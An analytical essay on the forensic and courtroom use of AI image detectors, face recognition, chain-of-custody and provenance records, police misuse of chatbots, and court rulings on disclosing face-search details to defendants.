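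The respondents' low confidence may be sensible, since experiments have found that people are poor at spotting fakes unaided. But it is a problem for a system that relies on a person to catch the software's errors. The respondents did not have much faith in the software either. Of the 51 who gave an opinion on AI detection tools, 14 called them ineffective and nine thought them reasonably effective.

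Several respondents asked for approved tools, standard methods and continuing training. MacDermott found that without these, many practitioners work by trial and error. She recommends teaching examiners to make deepfakes as well as detect them. Employers could start from SWGDE's training guidelines for image and video analysis, which were updated in July 2026.

### When two detectors agree

If trained examiners are scarce, police need better leads so that examiners waste less time on false alarms. One proposal is to require agreement between detectors, much as Scots law requires a second independent source for the crucial facts in a criminal case. Ali (2026) tested this idea in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. "Abductive" means looking for the explanation that best fits several pieces of evidence.

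The test ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 pictures from X made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 genuine photographs from Flickr. None of the detectors had been trained on that generator's pictures.

| What counts as a detection | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A flags the picture | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Detector B flags it | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Detector C flags it | 7.5% | 0.05% |
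| At least one of the three flags it | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two flag it | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three flag it | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring two flags removed most of the false positives but kept over two-thirds of the true detections. The likelihood ratio of a detection was about 42 under this rule and 14 for detector B alone. Requiring all three flags was nearly useless, because detector C flagged very few of these pictures with its badly set threshold.

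An examiner might be tempted to multiply the detectors' separate ratios. A flag from detector A has a ratio of about 5 and one from detector B about 14, which would give 73 for the pair. That calculation is valid only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Detector A wrongly flagged 336 genuine photographs and detector B wrongly flagged 110. If their mistakes were independent, they would be expected to share about 18:

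336 × 110 ÷ 2,000 = 18.5

Ali's totals imply that they actually shared 32 or 33, so the ratio when both flag a picture is about 42. Multiplying would overstate the evidence by roughly 70%.

The overlap is unsurprising because both detectors use SigLIP2, a general-purpose image model. Detectors that share components or training pictures can make the same mistakes. For example, if their training photographs include few portraits with artificially blurred backgrounds, both may treat the blur as a sign of AI. The second flag then adds little to the first, and it would add nothing if the two detectors were identical. Ali warns that training data may overlap more as models grow.

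On a subset of 400 pictures, a single commercial detector from Hive did better than agreement among several detectors. Hive caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged none of the 200 genuine photographs. Adding Hive and a watermark check to the original three detectors, and requiring three of the five to agree, also produced no false positives but caught only 69% of the fakes. Ali did not compare agreement with one detector set to a stricter threshold. The genuine photographs dated from 2004 to early 2014, before phones processed pictures as heavily as they do now, so false-positive rates on recent photographs could be quite different.

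Evidence of another kind usually makes better corroboration, because a second camera, a witness or a weather record probably won't be wrong for the same reason as a detector. The watermark check looks for SynthID, an invisible mark that some AI companies add to their pictures. It found the mark in 36 of the 200 generated pictures and none of the 200 genuine ones. A missing mark was weak evidence that a picture was genuine, because OpenAI's pictures in the sample from before 25 April 2026 had none.

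### A proposal for the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, often has to judge videos that strangers filmed and posted online. A suspect can claim that such a video is AI-generated without giving a reason. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes a three-stage procedure for handling these claims. Under this procedure, an alert from AI-detection software can prompt scrutiny but does not count as proof.

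The party offering the video first explains where it came from and how it was collected and preserved. Anyone who disputes it must then give a specific reason, such as missing originals, inconsistent metadata, or a documented detector alert about a particular face or stretch of audio. A general remark that AI can fake videos would not be enough, nor would an unsupported screenshot of a detector's score. If the reason is specific, the judges review the video as closely as its importance to the case warrants. They might order one side to hand over the original file, hear an expert, or give the video less weight, and in exceptional cases they might exclude it.

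The accused can only be required to give a modest reason for objecting to a video, not to prove that it is fake, because the ICC's founding treaty forbids making an accused person disprove the prosecution's case. If the prosecution holds the original video, the judges should consider ordering its disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague.

When a party relies on a detector's result, Dashti would have the judges ask which exact file, and which part of it, the detector examined. They would also ask what software version and threshold it used, what its error rates are on comparable material, and whether anyone else can reproduce the result. They would be just as cautious about a result that shows no sign of manipulation, since it doesn't prove that a video is authentic.

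ICC judges have not yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind. Dashti instead examines older cases, such as that of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, whose 2017 arrest warrant relied on social-media videos of alleged executions.

The procedure would stop empty objections, but a determined party could still find an alert to use. In Ali's test, at least one of three free detectors flagged a fifth of the genuine photographs. Someone could run a genuine video through many detectors and show the court only the result that flagged it as fake. To decide how much weight to give an alert, the court would need a list of every tool the party tried, including those that didn't flag the video.

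### Sorting pictures in child abuse investigations

Child abuse units have the strongest need for software that sorts files. Hashes let them recognise files that police already know, but neither a new photograph nor a newly generated picture will match, so someone has to work out which ones show real children.

Suppose a unit has 10,000 unfamiliar pictures, of which 1,000 are photographs of real children and 9,000 are generated. If software had the same error rates on these pictures as in Ali's test, three ways of using it would give these results.

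| Rule for calling a picture generated | Generated pictures set aside | Real photographs wrongly set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Detector B flags it | 7,119 | 55 |
| At least two of three detectors flag it | about 6,250 | 16 or 17 |
| All three flag it | 585 | 0 expected, but perhaps up to 2 |

More than 99% of the pictures that detector B sets aside are generated, but they also include 55 photographs of real children, any of which might be the only clue to a child who is still being abused. A manager who saw only the percentage might decide that nobody needs to look at the pictures set aside. The strictest rule avoids nearly all of these sorting errors but leaves people with more than 9,400 pictures to view.

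Checking a sample of the pile gives less protection than it seems to. An examiner who looked at 200 random pictures from those detector B set aside would have about a one in five chance of seeing none of the 55 real photographs. Finding one would show that the sorting had gone wrong, but the examiner would still have to find the others. Letting the software set the viewing order is safer than letting it remove pictures from the queue, because an examiner would still see any misplaced photograph, though later.

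Two categories are also too few for a sorting system. Van Lierop and colleagues describe manipulated and fully generated media as points on a continuous scale, and an altered picture may still show a real child. In SWGDE's example of the pasted picture, police ask a laboratory whether a child is real and whether anyone has manipulated the images. The analyst concludes that one image appears manipulated, which doesn't settle whether the child exists. The system therefore needs a label for altered pictures of real people and another for pictures it can't classify.

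### When a lead becomes the conclusion

The main objection to this view is that people may come to treat leads as conclusions. If nobody opens the pictures that software has marked as AI-generated, the software's label is the final decision, whatever the unit's policy is. Officers have also made arrests based on face-search results that were supposed to be only leads.

Even a conscientious examiner who knows that a detector has flagged a photograph may look harder for faults and give more weight to an ambiguous shadow. The examiner's opinion then partly repeats the detector's result, just as a second detector's flag can repeat the first. A court that hears both the opinion and the result may count the same evidence twice.

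SWGDE recommends withholding irrelevant information from examiners and having a second examiner check the work blind. Laboratories could treat detector scores similarly by asking examiners to record their findings before seeing the score. When software has chosen the files, examiners can guess that each one was flagged, so the laboratory would also have to mix in unflagged files. These steps take up staff time that the software was meant to save.

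Leads also get less scrutiny than evidence. ENFSI's guideline on evaluative reports covers only reports for court, not investigative or intelligence reporting, according to the slides on NIST's site. A police force could therefore follow the guideline at trial while using a detector with unknown error rates to decide whom to investigate or which pictures to ignore. Most of those decisions never reach court, so no defence lawyer can question the examiner about them.

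## The view that custody and origin records should carry the weight

Detectors and examiners both have to keep up with new generators. PA Consulting's *Deepfakes*, written for a Home Office challenge in 2024, concludes that software will never determine definitively whether a video is real, because ways of making fakes advance as fast as ways of detecting them. Some people therefore want courts to rely mainly on a file's documented history. Gazis and colleagues describe this as asking "where did this come from?" instead of "does it look fake?"

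The main attraction is that a good record of custody and origin doesn't go out of date the way a detector's error rates do. Suppose police copy footage from a shop's recorder in March and document every step. Their record of who held the footage and what they did with it will be just as accurate in June, even if a generator released that month can produce equally realistic video.

Courts already use custody records to establish where physical evidence came from. Nobody can tell by looking at a bag of white powder whose home it was found in, so the prosecution relies on testimony from the officer who seized it, the seal on the bag and the signatures of everyone who handled it. This chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it.

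### A shop's CCTV clip, from the recorder to court

Suppose a shop's camera records a robbery. The officer who collects the footage first compares the recorder's clock with the correct time. If the recorder shows 21:14 when the time is really 21:07, every time stamp in the footage is seven minutes fast, which could matter to a suspect with an alibi. The officer also notes the recorder's model, which camera filmed the robbery and who else can use the system. This can't wait long, because most recorders eventually overwrite old footage.

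The officer then exports the clip in the recorder's original format, which may need the manufacturer's own player. Exporting to a common format or filming the screen with a phone is easier, but both methods create a new video. Conversion can drop frames, change the playback speed and compress the picture again, which can destroy traces an examiner would want. Filming the screen also loses any time data stored with the frames.

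As soon as the export finishes, the officer computes its hash and stores the file as a master copy that nobody can overwrite. Everyone else uses a working copy, and a log lists each access and each new version. An invented log for this clip might begin as follows, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

| Date and time | Person | Action | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:40 | Officer | Exports 30 minutes from camera 2 | none | 7c1e |
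| 3 March, 14:05 | Evidence clerk | Makes a working copy | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 5 March, 09:30 | Examiner | Converts the copy to a common format | 7c1e | b240 |
| 9 March, 16:20 | Detective | Cuts out a still for a face search | b240 | 19fa |

The working copy has the same hash as the export because copying doesn't change the data. The conversion and the still are new files with new hashes, but the log links them to the original. If the face search leads to an arrest, a defence expert can repeat the conversion from the export and check whether it blurred or stretched the robber's face.

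To do that, the expert needs more than a playable copy, so the prosecution should disclose the original export, the player and the log. In England and Wales it must also disclose material that might reasonably weaken its case or help the defence, which could include a failed hash check or a detector result that conflicts with its case. PA Consulting recommends a summary of every change to a file, even a crop, and training for the officers, prosecutors and judges who will have to discuss hashes in court.

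### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. If the file at trial has the same hash as the exported file, the two are almost certainly identical, since the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Researchers have deliberately made pairs of different files that share a hash under two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on either alone.

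A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the first hash. If the shop owner edited the recording before the officer arrived, or staged the robbery with friends, every later check would still succeed. PA Consulting accepts this limit, saying that better custody procedures can show that evidence hasn't changed since police took ownership, whether or not it was already fake. It also mentions a 2019 British family case in which a mother used deepfake audio, made with instructions from online forums, to make the father seem aggressive. If she had given that recording to the police, its hash would have matched from then on.

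The same problem affects seized phones. Police control the copying, but the pictures on the phone may have come from anywhere, so PA Consulting classes them as unverified. It considers unverified material from the public the most likely to be fake, and police recordings the least likely. Custody records are therefore most complete for police recordings, where fakes are least likely.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. Adding a caption changes the hash, just as swapping a face does. If the log doesn't explain the difference, someone has to compare the files to find out what changed.

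The recorded hash also needs protection, because anyone who can replace both it and the file can make an altered file pass the check. The officer could prevent this by giving the shop owner a signed receipt with the hash printed on it.

### Certified copies in American courts

Before December 2017, a party that wanted to use a digital copy in a US federal court usually needed a witness to explain where it came from. Since then, two additions to Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certificate instead.

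Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, normally by comparing hashes. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and the qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result. For the robbery clip, a technician who maintains the shop's recorder could certify under 902(13) that it stores what the cameras capture. An examiner could certify under 902(14) that the court's file is identical to the export.

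The party using a certificate must give the other side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect both the certificate and the record. The certificate deals only with authenticity. In an example from the committee that drafted the rules, a certificate may show that a printout is a true copy of a web page, but the defendant can still argue that someone else wrote the words on it. A defendant in the robbery case could accept that the clip is genuine and still deny being the man in it.

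If prosecutors used Rule 902(13) for an AI detector's report, the person signing would have to certify that the detector produces accurate results, which is usually what the two sides dispute. It is much easier to certify that a recorder stores what its cameras capture.

### Recording what the AI did

If police run AI software on the clip, the log should also record that analysis in enough detail for another examiner to repeat it from the log alone.

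| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software and its AI model | Two versions can give the same picture different scores |
| Settings and threshold | A score of 0.82 is a detection at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.85 |
| Input file and its hash | The examiner may have tested a compressed copy instead of the original |
| Resizing, cropping or conversion | The model may have analysed only a small part of the detail |
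| Full output | A one-word result hides weak scores and any frames that passed |
| Reviewer, and what the reviewer already knew | A reviewer who had seen the score first may have been influenced by it |

Resizing is easy to overlook because software often does it automatically. If a program shrinks a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, a size that many image models use, the total falls from 12 million pixels to about 50,000, and a small edit could disappear. Another program might keep only the middle of the photograph at full resolution and never analyse the edges, so the two programs could disagree because they analysed different versions of the picture.

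The full output matters most for video. A forty-second clip at 25 frames per second has 1,000 frames, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine frames would flag about ten. A report that showed only those ten would make a genuine clip look heavily edited.

Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), an article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, lists questions that a defence lawyer might ask about case papers written with AI, including what information somebody gave the system, what it produced, whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence, and whether a complete record of the exchange exists. The same questions apply when an officer asks a chatbot whether a photograph is fake. Thorne warns that asking the AI to explain its answer doesn't create an audit trail, because it may generate a new explanation that doesn't describe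 how it reached the answer. For example, a convincing paragraph about shadows may have nothing to do with why the model called the photograph fake. The officer should therefore save the exact prompt and the whole exchange.

### Online detectors and changing models

Detectors on public websites make it hard to keep good records. A site may shrink or compress the picture before testing it, and the examiner can record only what they uploaded.

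Uploading also gives a private company a copy of the evidence. The company may store the picture or use it to train its models, and the picture may show a victim or an undercover officer. Uploading a child abuse image could itself be a crime.

Written rules don't always prevent this. England's Derbyshire Constabulary approved Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in May 2025 but barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the police watchdog is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective who allegedly entered sensitive case information anyway. The watchdog has made no finding. Software that runs offline on a force's own computers would avoid this risk.

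Relying on custody and origin records would also help when a detector's model changes. Suppose an online detector gives a disputed photograph a score of 0.93 in March. By the trial in November, the vendor has replaced the model and the same file scores 0.55. The new model may be better in general but worse on this kind of photograph. If the vendor hasn't kept the old model, the defence can't test it and the prosecution can't show that the first score was sound.

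A laboratory can keep a frozen copy of the software and model, with a hash to identify them, or require the vendor to keep one until all appeals are over. But the frozen model may miss something a later version would detect. The safest course is to run both versions before trial and report both results, even if they conflict.

### Signed photographs and videos

A provenance record can begin inside the camera, before police receive the file and the chain of custody starts. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The public knows the records as Content Credentials.

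A camera that supports the standard stores a secret key. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of it, combines the hash with details such as the time and the device, and signs the result with the key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the manufacturer. If somebody alters the picture, it no longer matches the hash, and if they alter the recorded hash or time, the signature is no longer valid.

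People can still make ordinary edits. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed entry that lists the changes and refers to the camera's entry. If the software listed its edits correctly, a detective could then see that someone had cropped and brightened a photograph but had not used any tool that adds or removes objects.

A valid camera signature is strong evidence that a particular kind of device signed that exact file. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a person can point a signing camera at a fake picture on a good screen. Cameras can also have flaws. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates for the Z6III, including those of honest owners, after a photographer used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not originally taken.

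Provenance records are also easy to lose. They are usually in the file's metadata, which many messaging apps and social networks discard when they compress a picture. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't include the original's record. The standard allows an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the record, but this works only if somebody added the watermark and kept the copy.

A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 5% of the genuine photographs that reach police still have a valid camera record, and no fakes do. All of the fakes and 95% of the genuine photographs would then lack a record, so the likelihood ratio for "fake" against "genuine" would be 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which is too close to 1 to be useful. If 90% of genuine photographs kept their records, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10, and a missing record would count against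 a picture. People who had used an old phone, or sent their photographs through an app that removes the record, would then face undeserved suspicion.

Adoption is still far from that. Leica sold the first camera with built-in support, the M11-P, in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added it to some of their professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in August 2025, sign every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25, released earlier that year, attached records to pictures edited with its AI tools but not to ordinary photographs.

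Most of these products sign still pictures, but police often need video. Sony released a professional camcorder in 2025 that signs its footage, and Axis, a Swedish security camera maker, has its own method of signing video in the camera. For body-worn cameras, police have relied more on the systems that store the footage. Axon, a leading American supplier, computes a hash of each file in its evidence system and logs who opens the file. PA Consulting suggested in 2024 that police explore hashing on the devices themselves, starting with body-worn cameras, emergency calls, public CCTV and video doorbells.

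### When the police are the source of the problem

Custody records depend on the police who keep them, and some recent cases show that police can introduce false material, by accident or allegedly on purpose.

In June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, seized fentanyl and methamphetamine from a house and photographed them. An officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to the photograph. ChatGPT added the badge but also garbled the text on the packaging and obscured or removed some of the items, according to the Sun Journal. The department posted the picture on Facebook, and hundreds of people commented, many pointing out signs of AI.

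On the Tuesday morning the department posted a denial, quoted in Reed's *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs*: "This is NOT an AI-generated photo." It suggested that the strange packaging was foreign. Then the officer showed a captain the original photograph. By about 1 p.m. the department had published the original and apologised. It no longer uses AI for social media posts.

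This case mostly supports keeping good records. The department's assurances were sincere but wrong, and the original photograph settled the argument within hours. Neither news report suggests that the altered picture was used against the six people charged. But if the officer had deleted the original and put the altered version into the evidence system, every later hash check would have verified the altered picture. A provenance record might have exposed the mistake sooner. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to ChatGPT's images since 2024, so checking the file the officer received would probably have shown that it was AI output.

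The allegations in Derbyshire are much more serious. In June 2026, *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (Police Professional, 2026) reported that the force had removed an officer from frontline duties and was investigating whether the officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". That article and *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* (Murphy-Johns, 2026) both reported that prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts that the conduct may have affected.

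The alleged fabrications are documents, not images. Unnamed sources quoted in Irish Legal News' *England* say a detective used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries. They say the detective told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material that would support charges. Several rape convictions are under review. As of late August, the detective faced no charges. TechSpot doesn't say whether the detective in the watchdog's Copilot inquiry is the same person.

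If the allegations are true, an ordinary chain of custody would not have stopped this. The detective was entitled to prepare case papers, so the log would have recorded an authorised person creating a document that nobody altered afterwards. To establish how the detective created it, investigators would need the prompt and the material that went into the chatbot.

A Court of Appeal judgment from September 2026 shows how useful origin records can be. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an officer from an unnamed force who gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a "tear-jerking" statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The judges called this "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case. They still rejected this ground of appeal. The sentencing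 judge had relied on only two facts from the statement, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her, and the victim had described both in the interview. Without the interview record, the judges would have found it much harder to separate her account from the chatbot's additions.

Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. An appeal judgment on police handling of child abuse investigations, published by Crimeline (2019), describes a case-file system that let users change or delete old entries and did not record who had done so.

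A log can make such changes detectable if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry from March, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so a person outside the force, such as a prosecutor or a court clerk, should regularly receive the latest hash. An officer could still falsify a file before logging it, but falsifying it months afterward would leave a trace.

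Custody and origin records don't help with a file that has no known history, such as an anonymous upload or the images in *State v. Amyda*, where investigators found no source device. A court can exclude such a file or rely on detectors and examiners instead. If it gave more weight to files with complete records, it would favour police footage over a bystander's clip that had passed through a messaging app, even in a case about police conduct.

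## The view that some uses should be barred or suspended

Civil liberties groups and many defence lawyers don't accept that police should go on using the software, especially for face search, even with better testing, trained examiners and careful logs. They argue that the people harmed by its mistakes never agreed to the risk, that police often hide their use of it, and that officers have ignored the safeguards they were supposed to follow.

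Few people chose to have their photographs in a face recognition gallery. American police search mugshots, driving licence photographs and, through the company Clearview AI, pictures copied from the internet. Licensed drivers can't opt out of the searches.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), point to studies in which the software produced more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the elderly. Police also search for members of some groups far more often. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) cites a review of a year's searches in New Orleans, where 14 of 15 requests concerned Black suspects. Because the software looks for similar faces, Black residents there would bear most of the risk of a false match even if its error rates were the same for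 everyone.

People can't challenge a facial recognition search they don't know about. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 cases from police in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The brief concerns *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case in which a detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" of the suspect. The detective didn't mention that it came from a Clearview search showing several people, or that every page of the results carried a warning to treat them only as leads.

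The trial judge suppressed the evidence that police found in Tolbert's home. An appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025. According to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, the appeal judges found no deliberate deception and thought the other evidence was enough for the warrant. By April 2026 prosecutors were again appealing against the suppression of the evidence.

Yu and Wessler count 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States, despite police policies and vendors' warnings that a match is not enough for an arrest. This count is a minimum, because other wrongly arrested people may never have learned that police ran a search. It can't be turned into an error rate, because the total number of searches is unknown.

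### A ban, a pause or a rule about arrests

Lesley, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants a ban at every level of government. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions already ban police use of face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. A bill introduced in Minnesota in February 2026, reported by Townhall, would extend a ban to all state and local agencies. Lesley's argument doesn't depend on error rates, because accurate software would still help police monitor protests and neighbourhoods they already watch closely.

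A ban can also be limited to particular uses. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) bars police from using live face recognition in criminal investigations and from searching with a sketch. It still allows searches of stored images for listed serious crimes.

In *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026), the British campaign group Big Brother Watch calls for a moratorium until the government legislates. Legislation could end that moratorium without making the software any more accurate. Someone who objects mainly to false matches would want a different condition for ending it, such as a maximum false-positive rate on real case images.

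The mildest demand is a rule against arresting or charging anyone on a software result alone. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts seven American states where a match can't be the sole basis for an arrest. California's police chiefs supported such a bill and ACLU California Action opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. Several men who had been wrongly arrested after face searches also thought the bill too weak, according to Biometric Update.

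They worry that the match can produce the evidence that appears to confirm it. An officer puts the matched person in a photo line-up, a witness picks him because he looks like the offender, and police then have a match and an eyewitness. Yu and Wessler say this sequence contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) forbids a line-up after a face match unless police have other evidence against the suspect, and Detroit police accepted a similar limit in a legal settlement. Maryland requires independently obtained evidence before a match can help to establish probable cause. However, Maryland's law covers only software used by police or at their direction, so it might not cover a case that Yu and Wessler describe, in which a bank investigator sent round a picture and somebody on a mailing list for police and private investigators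 ran the search.

### What Francisco Arteaga asked for

In November 2019 a man stole $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. A state intelligence centre searched for his face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to New York City police, who took a still from it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him from photo line-ups, although one of them was not there during the robbery.

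A rule against arrest on a match alone would not have protected Arteaga, because police also had the two witnesses. His lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph and the scored list of candidates, and the trial judge refused to order the rest. The judge reasoned that the witnesses' identifications had justified the arrest and that prosecutors didn't plan to mention the search at trial.

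In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the state's Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to supply the other 11 items. The judges reasoned that if the software had found the wrong man, the witnesses could not have picked the real robber from the line-up. The search might also have turned up another plausible suspect. The judges let the witnesses' identifications stand, but they wanted Arteaga to be able to challenge them.

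Three years later, in *State v. Miles*, New Jersey's highest court narrowed the ruling. The table groups the main items Arteaga sought and shows how the court treated them.

| Information about the search | What the defence could check | Ordered in *Miles*? |
|---|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Whether anyone has tested that version | Yes |
| Original and edited probe images | Whether police used a poor still or altered the face | Yes |
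| Other candidates, ranks and scores | Who else resembled the person in the probe image | Yes |
| Error rates and test results | How often the software makes mistakes, and on what images | Yes, including public figures |
| Information about the gallery | How many people it contains and where their pictures came from | Yes |
| Analyst's report and training | Why the analyst chose this candidate | Yes |
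| Source code and other trade secrets | Whether the design has faults | Not yet |

Arteaga's list didn't include the threshold. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in *Miles*, explained that police may set a low threshold to fill the list of candidates, so a man could rank first with a score that another force would ignore.

The list also didn't include a request to run the software. A defence expert could remove the defendant's photograph from the gallery and repeat the search. If a stranger then ranked first with almost the same score, the original match would be much less convincing. This test wouldn't require the source code, which may reveal little anyway because a face-search model's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training.

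Arteaga never received the information he had won on appeal. Prosecutors had not argued during the appeal that they couldn't obtain it, but afterwards they said they couldn't, largely because the search had taken place in New York, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty to get home to his children. The Policing Project recommends full disclosure before plea negotiations, when it could still affect a defendant's decision to plead guilty.

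### Later rulings on disclosure

In *Miles*, an informant gave police the Instagram account of a man seen near a 2021 murder in Jersey City. Police ran the account's profile picture through face-search software. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth of ten candidates, and in another the top five results were all pictures of him. Other witnesses identified him in footage from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the shooter.

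Prosecutors in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) argued that the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. The unanimous court rejected that as a reason to withhold the basic facts about the search, which it said would be the minimum needed for a fair trial in most cases. However, it refused to treat Arteaga's 13 items as an automatic checklist. The state's attorney general had already accepted that prosecutors should disclose how police used the software, and the police chiefs' association agreed that defendants could ask about it. Most of the remaining disagreement was about trade secrets.

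A Maryland case shows what can happen when nobody keeps the records. Prosecutors told Craig Johnson's lawyer about a face search eight days before his robbery trial, nearly a year after the lawyer had asked for the evidence. They produced a three-page email and said they didn't know which software police had used. The judge offered to postpone the trial, but Johnson, who had already spent a year in jail, went ahead, and a jury convicted him.

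In *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland* (Nazarian, 2025), the appeal court reversed Johnson's conviction. It held that a delay would have been pointless because prosecutors had nothing more to give him. The court also considered it irrelevant that prosecutors never mentioned the search to the jury, since the search was the only reason police had investigated Johnson. The ruling isn't binding precedent.

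Maryland's 2024 law, which took effect after Johnson's trial, requires prosecutors to disclose every relevant face search and the software and databases used. They must also disclose results "that led to further investigative action". A prosecutor might read this as excluding candidates whom police ignored, though one of them could be the real offender.

Defendants elsewhere have had less success. Lesley describes a Florida case in which police didn't tell Willie Lynch that the software had given his match only one star for confidence. An appeal court upheld his conviction because he hadn't shown a reasonable probability that the information would have changed the result. Other courts have refused requests to find out whether police used face recognition at all, calling them too speculative, so a defendant there needs evidence of a secret search before the court will order police to reveal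 it.

### Trade secrets

Software companies don't want competitors to see how their products work, and some make police sign non-disclosure agreements. Lesley describes a 2019 case in which New York police used a face search to find a man accused of stealing socks. Prosecutors said that giving him information about the technology would violate trade-secret protections.

New Jersey courts use a two-step test from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software. The side that wants secrecy must first show good cause for it. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information. Judges consider how specific the request is, whether expert testimony supports it, and whether a protective order could keep the material confidential.

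The second step can be circular, because a defendant may need to know how the software works before he can explain why he needs that information. Arteaga had an expert who could explain what the missing items would show. Miles had not yet produced comparable evidence, and his lawyer admitted that the source code might not help. The court left Miles free to ask again once he knew which software police had used.

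A protective order lets a defence expert inspect the software without revealing its secrets to competitors. Lesley wants legislatures to go further and follow an Idaho law that forbids trade-secret objections when defendants seek information about pretrial risk-assessment tools. Police could avoid many of these disputes by buying software only from vendors that agree to let defence experts test it.

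### The reply from police and ministers

Police and ministers reply that a ban would leave offenders free and victims unidentified. When the British government opened a consultation on face recognition in December 2025, policing minister Sarah Jones called the technology the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. Laperruque, who supports strict limits, accepts that the technology has proved useful for identifying unknown offenders from pictures of crimes. Maryland's restrictions don't apply when police are identifying missing or dead people.

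Tests have measured how often the software finds the right face, but not how many crimes it helps solve. The Metropolitan Police's live alerts were nearly all correct, but we don't know how many of those people officers would have found anyway, or how quickly. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar cases investigated with and without the software, and counting wrongful arrests as well as solved crimes. The New Orleans review found low effectiveness and few arrests, but 15 requests are too few to settle the question for other forces.

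Police also say that trained people check each match. A policy that requires two people to look at a match doesn't show how many wrong candidates they catch or miss. Researchers have run experiments to measure how accurately people compare faces, but to find out whether review works in practice, a force would have to record how many wrong candidates its reviewers rejected and how many they passed on.

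The claim about eyewitnesses is better supported. Mistaken identifications contributed to about 69% of the first 375 American convictions that DNA testing overturned. A ban on face searches would not prevent such errors.

But a face search can also make an eyewitness more likely to choose an innocent person. Suppose 100 witnesses view line-ups of six photographs that don't include the offender, and 30 of them pick somebody. If all six men resemble the offender equally, about five witnesses will pick the innocent suspect. If software chose the suspect because he looks unusually like the offender, 15 might pick him. Police who defend face searches on the ground that unaided witnesses are unreliable therefore need to compare how often witnesses err on their own with how often they err when software has chosen the suspect.

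### Whether the case extends to other image software

The case for a complete ban is weaker for manipulation detection. A detector examines a file that police already have, so it doesn't let them track people through a crowd. Banning it would also hurt defendants who say a prosecution video is fake. But a detector that wrongly flags a video as fake can discredit a victim's genuine recording or a suspect's alibi, so courts could forbid rejecting a video on a detector's result alone.

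Steganalysis is closer to face search because even a very accurate detector can cast suspicion on an innocent person by wrongly flagging a few images in a large photo collection. A rule against arresting or charging someone on the basis of a flag alone would make sense, particularly when nobody can extract a message. Police could still use the software to decide which images an examiner should study.

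The arguments for disclosure apply almost unchanged to both kinds of software. A defendant needs the same details that Dashti thinks judges at the International Criminal Court should ask for, as well as the results that police chose not to use. If steganalysis flagged 500 pictures on his computer and prosecutors mention only two, the defence could use the other 498 to show the jury that a flag is weak evidence.

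## Whether detectors of edited and generated images work on real case material

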